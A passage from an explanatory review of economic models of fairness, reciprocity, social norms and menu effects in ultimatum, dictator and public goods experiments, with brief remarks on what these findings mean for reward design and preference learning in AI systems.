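The envy-and-guilt model did better when helping the poorest also reduced the gaps. In two versions that tested it directly against the share model, 60% of choices matched its prediction and 23% matched the share model's. Engelmann and Strobel attribute this success to maximin preferences. In a statistical analysis of all the choices that included the total payoff and the lowest payoff, measures of envy and guilt added no significant explanatory power.

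Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that economics students are unusual. They repeated a version in which person 2 always gets 4 and chooses whether persons 1 and 3 get 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. Maximin preferences don't affect the choice, because the lowest payoff is always 4. "Economics" in the table includes business students.

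| Participants | 14 and 5 (largest total) | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 (smallest gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin | 60.0% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Economics students, Munich | 57.8% | 14.7% | 27.5% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 53.5% | 15.5% | 31.0% |
| Other students, Munich | 25.3% | 20.5% | 54.2% |
| Other students and finance employees, Zurich | 32.7% | 15.4% | 51.9% |

Across all the data, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal division, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. In the Zurich sample, people's political views made almost no difference. The data can't show whether economics courses teach students to value efficiency or attract students who already do.

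Fehr and colleagues also criticised the statistical analysis. The measures of envy, guilt, own payoff and total payoff in these games overlap so completely that the analysis has to omit at least one, and the results depend on which one it omits. Leaving out guilt, for instance, makes total payoff look unimportant. The analysis describes an average participant, although a third of the Berlin students had chosen the most equal division.

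The reply shows that the preference for efficiency was much weaker outside economics courses. It is less convincing as evidence for inequity aversion, because a spiteful person in last place would also choose to give the others 8 and 7, a total of 15 instead of 19. Even among the non-economists, a quarter to a third chose the largest total, which no ordinary version of inequity aversion explains. A model for general use must therefore allow for at least two kinds of people, those who would accept a smaller total for the sake of equality and those who would not.

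### What the models explain

Inequity aversion explains behaviour best in games where players respond to each other. It explains, for example, why even selfish proposers make decent offers. With the mixture of types that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a selfish proposer who offers a third of 10 units keeps 6.7 if the responder accepts. The chance of that is 90%, so she earns 6 on average. Offering a quarter would leave her 7.5 but with only a 60% chance of acceptance, for an average of 4.5, so a third is her best offer.

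The model also explains why responders accept tiny offers when they have rivals. Suppose a proposer offers £1 out of £10 to two responders, Anna and a rival, and picks one at random if both accept. If Anna refuses and her rival accepts, the proposer still gets £9 and Anna gets nothing. Her refusal can't make the payoffs equal, so she may as well take her chance of the £1. In a small experiment by Güth and colleagues, 71% of responders in the last round were willing to accept nothing. In another experiment, run in four countries, nine proposers competed for one responder, who was getting almost everything after five or six rounds. The model predicts this result for any mixture of types. Fehr and Schmidt concluded that fairness should matter more for wages than for prices. An underpaid worker can reduce the employer's profit by working less hard, but a shopper has no similar option.

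The same assumed types also explain the effect of punishment in the public goods game. When each pound contributed returns 50p to each player, four players can sustain contributions only if all of them have a β of at least one half. A random group meets this condition less than 3% of the time, so contributions should collapse. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. When punishment is possible, an envious player who has contributed will pay to reduce a free rider's payoff to the level of her own. Her threat is credible even in the last round, and one such player can be enough to keep the others contributing. Under the model, a random group has a 61% chance of being able to sustain full contributions, and about 80% of players did contribute everything in the early experiments with punishment. Fehr and Schmidt call this a crude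 test, but they took the weights from a different game and did not adjust them to fit these results.

The model also produces behaviour that looks like reciprocity, although a player's utility function contains nothing about how the other player has treated them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation pays £6 each and a lone defector gets £9 to the other's £1. Suppose Ben now moves after seeing Anna's choice. If she cooperates, he gets a utility of 6 from cooperating and 9 − 8β from defecting, so he cooperates if his β is above 0.375. If she defects, he defects too, because cooperating would leave him both poorer and far behind her. A selfish Anna who knows that Ben will match her choice will cooperate. Experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite find much more cooperation from first movers than from players who choose simultaneously.

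## Can a model of payoffs capture reciprocity?

Suppose Ben has £10 to divide and offers Anna £2. If he could have offered an even split, she may well feel insulted. If his only other option was to keep everything, the same £2 looks almost generous. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested whether responders in the ultimatum game react to this difference. The proposer could always offer 8:2 (8 for himself, 2 for the responder), and the experimenters varied what else he could offer. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) and *On the Nature of Reciprocity* (Nicklisch and Wolff, 2011) report how often responders refused 8:2.

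| Proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8:2 |
|---|---|
| 5:5 | 44% |
| 2:8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10:0 | 9% |

No outcome-based model can produce these four rates, because Anna always chooses between the same two outcomes, 8:2 and nothing for either player, and Ben's other option doesn't affect the utility of either one. If people differ, the share who prefer nothing to 8:2 is still the same in every version. If they make mistakes, the chance of a mistake depends on the same two utilities, so it doesn't change either. Capraro and colleagues add that outcome-based utility still can't explain results of this kind when combined with other decision rules, such as minimising regret.

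Under the envy-and-guilt formula, Anna refuses 8:2 if her α is above one third, which is true of 70% of people in the mixture that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999. The formula therefore predicts a 70% refusal rate in all four versions. The actual rate never exceeded 44%, and it was five times as high in one version as in another.

People's stated views follow the same pattern. Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of divisions of 10 francs from −100 to +100. On average, an 8:2 split that left the student with 2 francs scored −72 when the other person could have chosen any division and −48 when the only alternative was 2:8. It scored −32 when there was no alternative and −9 when every alternative was worse for the student. The students apparently did not expect anyone to be generous if that meant ending up far behind.

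### Offers from a computer

A computer that draws offers at random has no intentions, so its offers provide another test. In 1995 Blount compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers from a computer and from a third party with no stake in the result. An outcome-based function predicts the same refusals in each case. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2005) reports that responders would accept substantially less from the computer, but not from the third party. Some responders still refused very unequal offers from the computer, which a theory based only on intentions cannot explain.

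Flaws in Blount's design make the comparison less certain. Where people made the offers, participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned their role, so they had already put themselves in the proposer's place. In one version, the experimenters secretly made the offers and paid participants a flat fee.

In Offerman's 1999 experiment, participants were 67% more likely to reduce another person's payoff when that person had chosen to hurt them than when a computer had made the choice. But as Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) point out in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, Offerman did not match the computer's odds to people's choices, so some participants may have been angry at what they saw as an unfair device.

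### Rabin's kindness function

The economist Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people want to be kind to those who mean to be kind to them, and unkind to those who do not. He measured Ben's kindness to Anna as

B = (what Ben gives Anna − fair payoff) / (most he could give her − least he could give her)

The fair payoff is halfway between the most and the least Ben could give her, leaving out options that are worse for one of them and better for neither. Anna's kindness to Ben, A, has the same form. Her utility is

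U = x + B(1 + A)

where x is her own payoff. When B is positive, she gains from being kind to Ben. When it is negative, she gains from hurting him.

If every payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is cut to a tenth, joint cooperation pays 60p each, joint defection pays 30p each, and a lone defector gets 90p while the other player gets 10p. Suppose Ben cooperates and expects Anna to cooperate too. He gives her 60p when he could have given her 10p, so the fair payoff is 35p and his kindness is 25/50 = 0.5. In pounds, Anna's utility is 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.35 if she cooperates and 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.15 if she defects, so she cooperates.

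If Ben defects and expects her to defect, his kindness is −0.5. Defecting then gives her 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and cooperating gives her 0.10 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.65, so she defects. The game therefore has at least two equilibria, which are combinations of choices and expectations that confirm each other. Both players are kind in one and hostile in the other.

As Fehr and Schmidt note, the size of the payoffs matters too much in this formula. With the original payoffs, Anna gets 6.75 from cooperating with a kind Ben and 9.25 from defecting, so she defects. She would also defect in the small game if the modeller wrote her payoffs as 60 and 90 pence instead of 0.60 and 0.90 pounds. Kindness has no unit and stays between −1 and 0.5, so its importance relative to money depends on the unit used for money.

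Rabin's measure also fits the four refusal rates only loosely. If Ben has two possible offers and expects Anna to accept either, the worse one always scores −0.5 and the better one 0.5, so an 8:2 offer is equally unkind whether he passed over 5:5 or 2:8. When 8:2 is his only possible offer, its kindness is zero and Anna should accept it, but 18% of responders refused.

### Utility that depends on beliefs

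Ordinary game theory gives each player a fixed utility for each way the game can end. Kindness doesn't fit this scheme, because whether Ben was kind to Anna depends on what he thought his action would do to her, and so on how he expected her to respond. In 1989 Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti developed psychological game theory, in which utility can depend on beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

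Guilt is a simple example. In a model by Charness and Dufwenberg, a trustee feels guilty if she returns less than she believes the trustor expects. She feels guilty about returning £5 if she thinks he expects £7, but not if she thinks he expects £5. In their trust-game experiments, trustees who had promised to return money were more likely to do so than trustees who could not send messages. The promise did not change the payoffs, but it gave the trustor a reason to expect more.

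Rabin's theory covers only games in which two players choose at the same time. If a modeller applies it to a prisoner's dilemma in which Ben moves second, it allows an equilibrium in which he cooperates whatever Anna does. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the theory to games with several moves and any number of players. In their version, players update their view of each other's intentions after every move, and they must respond sensibly even to moves that nobody expected. Kindness is an amount of money, so it does not fade as the stakes rise. For two players, the utility function is

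U = x + R · B · A

where R is the weight on reciprocity, B is Ben's kindness to Anna and A is her kindness to him.

Consider the ultimatum game in which Ben can offer 8:2 or 5:5, and suppose Anna would certainly accept 5:5. Let q be the probability of acceptance that, in Anna's view, Ben had in mind when he offered 8:2. From his point of view, the offer gives her 2q on average, while 5:5 would have given her 5. The halfway point is (5 + 2q)/2, so his kindness is

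B = 2q − (5 + 2q)/2 = q − 2.5

This is negative for any q. If Anna refuses, she loses 2 and Ben loses 8, so she gains R × 8 × (2.5 − q) from returning his unkindness, which is 2.5 − q when R = 1/8.

If she thinks Ben was sure she would accept, q is 1 and the gain is 1.5. This is less than the 2 she would give up, so she accepts. If she thinks he was sure she would refuse, q is 0 and the gain is 2.5, so she refuses. Either expectation proves correct. A selfish Ben offers 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, although Anna has the same preferences in both.

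To predict Anna's choice, a modeller therefore needs to know both her R and what she thinks Ben expected. He cannot infer that belief from her choice alone, because a refusal could come from a high R or a low q. Experimenters can ask participants about their beliefs, but people may adjust their answers to justify what they did.

The game also becomes harder to solve. In an ordinary game with known payoffs, the modeller can start at the last move and work backwards. Here the value of the last move depends on earlier expectations about it, so the modeller must find choices and beliefs that are consistent with each other at every point. Fehr and Schmidt describe the analysis as very complex even for extremely simple games, and complain that the theory has no formal way to rule out implausible equilibria.

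In Levine's model, the weight Anna puts on Ben's payoff depends on his character rather than on her beliefs about his intentions. The weight is (a + λb)/(1 + λ), where a is her altruism, b is his, and λ measures how much his altruism matters to her. If a = 0 and λ = 0.8, her weight is zero when Ben is neutral, and she accepts an 8:2 split. If she believes that b = −0.9, her weight is −0.4 and she refuses, because 2 − 0.4 × 8 is negative. Ben's choice to offer 8:2 when he could have offered 5:5 is evidence that b is low. Ordinary game theory can handle this model, but it too can have several equilibria, because what Anna can infer about Ben from an offer depends on which kinds of people would make it.

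### Combining intentions with payoffs

Falk and Fischbacher keep the product of the two kindnesses but measure Ben's kindness by the gap between his payoff and Anna's. They multiply the gap by an intention factor, which is 1 if he had a reasonable way to treat her better. If he did not, the factor is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she minds unequal outcomes nobody intended. In the full version of the model, 2:8 does not count as a reasonable alternative to 8:2, because it would put Ben as far behind Anna as she is now behind him.

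Treat the £10 as 1 unit and let p be the probability that Anna accepts 8:2. In equilibrium, Ben's expectation is correct, so the expected gap is 0.6p. Refusing costs Anna 0.2 and costs Ben 0.8. If he could have offered 5:5, she is indifferent when

0.2 = R × 0.6p × 0.8

With R = 0.75, p is 0.56, so she refuses 44% of the time. This equilibrium is unique because a higher chance of acceptance makes the offer more unkind and refusal more attractive. In the Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger example, a higher chance of acceptance made the offer less unkind, so each expectation could be self-fulfilling.

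If Ben had no reasonable alternative, the right-hand side is multiplied by ε. With ε = 0.68, Anna refuses 18% of the time. The table compares the kindness of 8:2 in the two models, assuming Ben expects her to accept. The last column uses the same ε and units of £1.

| Ben's other option | Refused 8:2 | Kindness, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Kindness, Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | 44% | −1.5 | −6.0 |
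| 2:8 | 27% | −3.0 | −4.1 |
| None | 18% | 0 | −4.1 |
| 10:0 | 9% | +1.0 | −4.1 |

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure rates an 8:2 offer as most unkind when Ben could have offered 2:8, but responders refused it more often when he could have offered 5:5. Falk and Fischbacher's measure correctly predicts the highest refusal rate and explains why some people refuse an offer Ben could not avoid. It treats the other three cases as identical, and with the values above it predicts 18% for each, the average of the observed 27%, 18% and 9%. Since R and ε could be adjusted to fit the data, matching one rate and one average is a weak test.

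### History in a reward function

A designer who wants a learning system to be reciprocal faces the same problem. Suppose the reward depends only on the final state of the world, and the state includes only who has what. "£8 for Ben and £2 for Anna" is then a single state with a single reward, whether Ben chose it over an even split, had no choice or left it to dice. Maximising this reward gives the system no reason to refuse the offer in one case and accept it in another, however long it is trained.

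The designer can solve this part of the problem by adding history to the state. If the state records what Ben could have offered and whether he made the choice, the reward for accepting 8:2 can be lower when he passed over 5:5. An assistant selling a bicycle would need a similar record. It might accept £80 from a buyer who said from the start that she had no more, but refuse it from one who had agreed to pay £100 and then lowered her offer at the door.

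The state needs an estimate of what the other person knew and intended, as well as a record of moves. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had people bargain over 100 chips. In one version, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Fehr and Schmidt report that responders refused unequal splits much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value. The same offer could be greedy or an honest mistake, depending on what the proposer knew. An assistant that misjudges what someone knew or intended may punish a person who meant no harm.

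A further difficulty is that Ben's expectations of the assistant depend on how it usually behaves, and training changes that. If the reward followed the Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger example, the assistant would get more reward for doing what its partners expect, whether that is accepting or refusing an 8:2 offer. Two copies with the same reward function could settle into opposite habits because their first partners expected different things.

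### How much payoffs still explain

Defenders of distributional models can reply that much of the behaviour remains when intentions are absent. Responders refused an 8:2 split 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered 5:5, and 18% of the time when the proposer had no choice. Intentions cannot easily explain the 18%, so on this comparison about two fifths of the refusals in the first case need no bad intention.

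Falk and colleagues measured the share more carefully in their 2000 paper, with 112 students in Zurich. Two players started with 12 points each. Player A could give B up to 6 points, which the experimenters tripled, or take up to 6 from B. B could then reward A by transferring points, or spend points to reduce A's payoff by three times as much. In some pairs A chose the move, and in others an experimenter rolled dice in front of B to decide it. The odds matched how often people had chosen each move in an earlier experiment, and B knew them in both versions.

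| | A chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Average change B made to A's payoff after A took 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Average change B made to A's payoff after A gave 6 | +6.6 | +1.4 |
| Players B who rewarded giving or punished taking | 76% | 39% |
| Players B who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |

Each extra point that A gave, or refrained from taking, raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by 0.3 points when dice determined it. Payoffs alone therefore account for roughly a quarter of the response in this game. This estimate is uncertain because the effect with dice was only weakly significant.

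Payoffs play a larger role in another experiment by the same researchers, which Fehr and Schmidt describe. In the ordinary version, 56% of responders refused 8:2 when the proposer could have offered 5:5. In the other version, refusing took 2 units from each player, leaving 6 and 0. This kept the gap at 6 and reduced the responder's share of the money, so neither model of inequity aversion predicts any refusals. Still, 19% refused. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of ordinary refusals fit a pure taste for punishment. The true share could be higher, because refusing in the second version took only 2 units from the proposer instead of 8, and some people who wanted to punish may have decided that this was not worth giving up their own 2 units.

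It is less clear whether intentions matter when people reward kindness. In a 1996 experiment by Charness, workers put in more effort for higher wages even when a random device set the wage. At high wages, they worked equally hard whether the device or an employer had set the pay. Falk and colleagues suggest that some workers wanted to raise the total payoff, since effort brought the employer more than it cost the worker. In their own game, rewards transferred payoff between players without raising the total, and intentions affected both rewards and punishments.

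Nicklisch and Wolff tried to separate inequity aversion from reciprocity in each of 153 responders. Each responder was offered part of €12 by a proposer. A responder who refused kept a fixed fraction of the offer, either a half or a quarter, and could then set the proposer's payoff at any level the remaining money allowed, at no further cost to herself. An inequity-averse responder should make the two payoffs equal. Under the standard reciprocity models, a responder who refuses even a slightly unkind offer should leave the proposer with nothing, because harsher punishment costs her no more.

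Fewer than 10% of responders maximised their own money, and 16% to 17% behaved as inequity aversion predicts. Between 18% and 38% fitted the standard reciprocity models, depending on how much of the offer they lost by refusing. Another 27% to 47% varied their punishment with the offer, leaving the proposer more when the refused offer was better. When refusing cost more, about a fifth of responders seemed to switch from this graded punishment to the harshest one available, which none of the models predicts.

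## Can norms, menus and wording be put into a utility function?

Reciprocity can explain why responders care about the offers a proposer passed over, but it has no role in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice. Yet dictators also change their choices when the available payoffs stay the same. Many stop giving once they can also take money, some pay to leave the game, and ownership and wording can affect what they choose.

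### Options to give and take

In List's (2007) *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, each dictator started with $10 and each recipient with $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give up to $5. In other versions, they could also take money from the recipient. In one of these, both players had first earned their money by handling mail for a charity.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave | Average transfer |
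|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

Only about 20% of dictators took the $1 when they could. But the share who gave anything halved, and gifts no longer clustered at $2.50, the amount that made the two payoffs equal.

This should not happen under the payoff models described earlier, in which a dictator has one best division and her utility falls steadily as she moves away from it in either direction. If taking is not allowed, a dictator who would like to take money gives nothing, and the others choose as they would if it were allowed. The share who gave nothing in the ordinary version should therefore equal the share who gave nothing or took $1 in the second version, but the shares were 29% and 65%. Cox, List and colleagues (2024), in *Moral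 Costs and Rational Choice*, point out that this difference counts against both inequity aversion and the constant-elasticity form.

A stranger utility function might still fit the results. Suppose a dictator ranks taking $1 first, giving $2.50 second and giving nothing last. She would give in the ordinary version and take in the other, and her choices would be consistent. Capraro and colleagues nevertheless consider the results clearly inconsistent with outcome-based preferences, because giving nothing became more popular once taking was possible. Cox and colleagues disagree. Their caution is reasonable, because the share choosing exactly zero rose from 29% of 24 dictators to about 45% of 46, a difference that could easily be chance.

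In a 2014 experiment by Korenok and colleagues, which Cox and colleagues discuss, dictators always chose among the same divisions of $20, and only the starting owner of the money varied. Recipients ended up with $4.05 on average when the dictator started with everything and $6.31 when the recipient did. No utility function over final payoffs can account for this difference, because the available outcomes were identical.

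However, single studies often find no significant effect of ownership. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments and found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money when they had to take it and 27.5% when they had to give it. Fourteen studies had found more generosity in the taking version, three had found less and 16 had found no significant difference, often because their samples were too small to detect an effect of this size. Chowdhury and colleagues reported in 2017 that women, but not men, left recipients more in the taking version than in the giving version. Von Blanckenburg, Tebbe and Iseke (2023) used the same design with German students and did not replicate this difference between women and men.

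The effect of adding a take option has replicated better. In a representative Danish sample, the share of givers fell from 74% to 34%. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) found a fall from 64% to 42% among students in Brno, just short of statistical significance. When recipients had chosen to enter the game, the share fell only from 50% to 43%. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant, but it might mean that people respond less to the menu when somebody has asked for help.

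### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked dictators to divide $10 and then offered them $9 to leave instead. If a dictator left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. Nobody who cares only about payoffs should accept the offer, because a selfish dictator can keep $10 and a generous one can keep $9 and give the other dollar away.

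Even so, 20 of 61 dictators left, including 17 of the 43 who had just decided to give something. In another version, recipients never learned where any money came from, whether or not the dictator stayed. Only one of 24 dictators left that game. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people give to meet the recipient's expectations, and they suggested the utility function

U = x − a · |e − g|

where x is the dictator's payoff, g is her gift, e is what she thinks the recipient expects and a is how much she minds missing that amount. If e is $5 and she gives nothing, her utility is 10 − 5a. If she leaves, the recipient expects nothing and her utility is 9, so she prefers leaving to giving nothing whenever a is above 0.2.

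This formula predicts too many departures. Anyone who gives more than $1 purely to meet expectations should prefer to leave with $9, yet 26 of the 43 givers stayed. Some of them presumably cared about the recipient, as Dana and colleagues accept. An assistant that sees only a user's gifts can't tell whether the user cares about the recipient or is just meeting expectations. One user who always contributes to office collections might want to hear about every collection, while another would rather never see the email.

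### Truth and wording

In a 2005 experiment by Gneezy, a sender knew which of two options would earn a receiver more money and sent a message about it. The receiver then picked an option without seeing the payoffs. Many senders told the truth even though lying would have earned them more. Concern for the receiver's income can't fully explain this, because people chose differently between the same payoffs when there was no message. In another common task, participants roll a die in private and earn more by reporting certain numbers. The experimenter can't tell whether any one participant lied, but can estimate how much lying occurred by comparing all the reports with what fair dice would produce. Participants lie far less than they would if they cared only about money.

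Wording can change choices even when nobody could be deceived. Capraro and colleagues describe an ultimatum experiment in which responders turned down offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people choose the larger total when it is labelled "more generous", and more choose the equal division when it is labelled "more fair". An assistant that summarises options for its user has to pick such labels, which may change what the user chooses.

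In the best-known naming effect, players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate more when the experimenter calls it the Community Game than when it is called the Wall Street Game or the Stock Market Game. But Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, report that the effect disappears when one player moves first and the other sees the move. The name may therefore change what players expect from each other rather than their preferences.

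### A cost for breaking a norm

Fehr and Schurtenberger define a social norm as a commonly known standard of behaviour, based on widely shared views about how members of a group ought to act. They model it by subtracting a cost from a person's payoff when she falls short of the standard:

U = x − γ(c − c\*)² if c is below c\*

U = x if c is at least c\*

Here x is her own payoff, c is how much she cooperates, c\* is the least cooperation the norm requires and γ (gamma) is how strongly she wants to comply. A person with γ = 0 is selfish. Going beyond the norm brings no extra reward in this model.

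In the London public goods game, each pound contributed costs the contributor 50p. A player gains by contributing more until she is 1/(4γ) pounds below the norm, where the cost of another penny equals the discomfort it spares her. With γ = 0.25, she contributes £1 less than the norm requires. Fehr and Schurtenberger argue that the norm in such games is conditional cooperation, which means contributing at least as much as the others do on average. If four players with γ = 0.25 each expect the others to contribute £5, they all contribute £4. In the next round they expect £4 and contribute £3, and by the fifth round they contribute nothing. The formula therefore reproduces the decline in contributions that experimenters see when a group plays repeatedly.

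The same norm can explain the Community Game. A friendly name makes players more likely to expect cooperation from each other, and players who expect cooperation cooperate themselves. Someone who has already seen the other player's move doesn't have to guess, so the name has no effect on her. The norm does not explain why people pay to punish free riders, which Fehr and Schurtenberger attribute to other motives.

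The formula's prediction about the take option is less clear. If the norm requires a gift of $2.50 in every version of the game, adding an option to take $1 changes nothing. The modeller can fit the data by assuming that the norm changes with the menu, but could have fitted the opposite result the same way. Fehr and Schurtenberger warn that almost any behaviour can be explained by norms unless researchers identify the norms separately.

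### Measuring the norm

Krupka and Weber introduced a way to do this in 2013. The researcher describes a situation to a group of raters and lists every available action. In Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, the list consisted of 11 ways to split £10, made either by a person or by an AI model on a person's behalf. Each rater marks each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, always in the social sense. The raters' task is to guess the common view. The researcher draws one of the actions at random and pays a bonus, here 50p, to raters whose answer for it matches the most common answer. The four answers then count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the average for each action is its measured appropriateness, N. Krupka and Weber put this number directly into the utility function:

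U = v(x) + γN

where v(x) is the value of the money the action brings and γ is again the person's concern for the norm.

Their raters considered keeping everything much less inappropriate when the dictator could also take. The table uses invented ratings of this kind for a dictator with γ = 2. It counts only the $5 she may give away and anything she takes.

| Choice | Rating, giving only | Utility | Rating, taking possible | Utility |
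|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Give nothing | −0.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Take $1 | – | – | −1.0 | 4.0 |

The dictator gives $2.50 in the ordinary game and nothing when she could take $1, although she never takes it. Her γ is the same in both games. Raters also judged leaving the game much less inappropriate than staying and keeping everything, which fits the behaviour of dictators who pay to leave.

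Researchers can also measure γ separately. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had participants steer a figure past five red traffic lights. Waiting for green cost them money, and the only reason to wait was a rule. Those who waited longer gave more in the dictator game and contributed more to public goods. When N comes from one group and γ from an unrelated task, the model makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

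It can still measure the wrong norm. Capraro and colleagues describe a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. She may refuse the steak even though she knows most people find it appropriate. Some later models therefore use each person's own view of what is right, alone or alongside the shared norm. That helps explain the vegan's choice, but a person's stated view may partly be an excuse for what she wanted to do anyway. Ratings from strangers are less open to that suspicion.

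### If everyone did the same

Alger and Weibull (2013) took a different starting point, Kant's idea that one should act in a way that one could want everyone to act. For a game in which both players have the same options, their utility function is

U = (1 − k) · π(a, b) + k · π(a, a)

where π(a, b) is the money a player gets if she does a and the other player does b. The second term is what she would get if both did a. The weight k, which researchers can estimate from choices, runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for a fully Kantian one.

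In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if Anna expects Ben to cooperate, cooperating is worth 6 to her. Defecting would bring her £9, but only £3 if Ben defected too, so it is worth 9(1 − k) + 3k, or 9 − 6k. She cooperates if k is above 0.5. If she expects him to defect, cooperating is worth (1 − k) + 6k, or 1 + 5k, and defecting is worth 3, so she cooperates if k is above 0.4. A strongly Kantian Anna, with k above 0.5, cooperates whatever she expects Ben to do. With a k of 0.45, she would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the reverse of what conditional cooperators do.

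The formula does worse with the dictator game. To apply it, the modeller has to assume that Anna chooses before she knows her role. If everyone in the dictator's role gave away £g out of £10, she would get £(10 − g) half the time and £g the other half, which averages £5 whatever g is. Universal giving therefore earns her nothing extra, so she gives nothing unless k is exactly 1. She might favour sharing if the modeller also assumed that a pound was worth more to her when she had little.

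The formula also cannot explain the effects of menus and wording. Adding a take option or renaming the game does not change what would happen if everyone gave $2.50 or if everyone gave nothing. As Capraro and colleagues note, a modeller could replace money with some broader payoff, but the theory does not specify which one.

### Utility from descriptions

Capraro and colleagues favour a more radical change, in which utility depends on how people describe what happens. In the language-based games that Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass introduced in 2013, the modeller first chooses a language, the set of statements that matter to a player, and then assigns a utility to each complete and consistent combination of those statements. If the language contains both "I rejected his offer" and "I reduced his payoff", the two can have different utilities even when they refer to the same act with the same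 payoffs.

The language can include beliefs, as in psychological game theory, and it can be coarse. A shopper who thinks of prices as "around $300" or "around $20,000" might drive across town to save $50 on the cheaper item but not on the more expensive one, because $19,950 is still "around $20,000".

This freedom makes games harder to solve. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma hate living up to low expectations, and each loses a lot of utility by defecting when the other was certain of it. If Bob is certain that Alice will defect, she cooperates. If he has any doubt, she defects. Bob's expectations therefore can't be correct, even if Alice chooses at random, so the game has no equilibrium of the usual kind.

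A larger problem is how to assign the utilities. A modeller who gives "more fair" a high value after seeing people choose it has only restated the result. Capraro and colleagues suggest using sentiment analysis, in which a computer estimates the emotional tone of text, to help assign values to words. If these estimates were made before the experiment, the results could contradict the theory.

### Sen on menus

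The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that following a norm can make choices depend on the menu without making them irrational. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the fruit basket, so she politely takes nothing. She would have taken one if there had been two.

The guest's choices violate a condition that Sen had called property α, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. She takes an apple when two are on offer, but takes nothing when that apple is the only one. No utility function that gives one fixed number to "apple" and another to "nothing" can describe her choices. Yet she follows a simple rule, and anyone who knows it can predict what she will choose. Sen concluded that choices cannot be judged consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them,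 such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Many AI systems that learn from human choices rely on a similar condition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common assumption, that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. Under this rule, the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. Suppose a system fitted one such function to all of List's dictators in the ordinary game, where 71% gave and 29% did not. If the system were then given the fact that 20% would take $1 in the second version, it would divide the other 80% in the same proportions and predict that 57% would give, but only 35% did.

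### Describing outcomes more finely

Defenders of standard theory can reply that the guest's preferences are consistent once the modeller describes the outcomes properly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes, and she likes only the second. Likewise, "giving nothing when I could have taken" differs from "giving nothing when I could only give", and getting money by lying differs from earning the same amount honestly.

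This reply always works formally. Let S be the menu and x an option on it, and treat each pair (x, S) as a separate outcome. Set U(x, S) = 1 if the person chooses x from S, and 0 otherwise. She then maximises U on every menu, whatever she chooses. She can't violate property α, because no outcome appears on two menus. If wording matters too, the modeller can add it to the description of each outcome.

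If every option counts as a new outcome on every menu, the theory no longer rules out any pattern of choices. With four options there are 11 menus of two or more, and a person could choose one option from each in 20,736 different ways. Only 24 of these patterns fit a fixed ranking of the four options, so a person who follows such a ranking gives the theory strong support. When outcomes are specific to each menu, all 20,736 patterns fit. The modeller also can't use choices from one menu to predict choices from another. Watching a dictator in the ordinary game and in the version with a $1 take option gives the modeller no prediction for a $5 take option.

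A finer description of the options is useful only if it ignores most distinctions. "The last one or not" works well for the guest, since it predicts that she will also leave the last pear and will take an apple from a basket of six. Cox and colleagues propose something similar for sharing money. In their model, the menu affects choices only through what each player starts with and the lowest payoff each could reasonably expect. Leaving a recipient $4 out of $10 looks generous if she could have got nothing, but it is the most selfish option if $4 was the least she could get. Property α still applies whenever these reference points stay the same.

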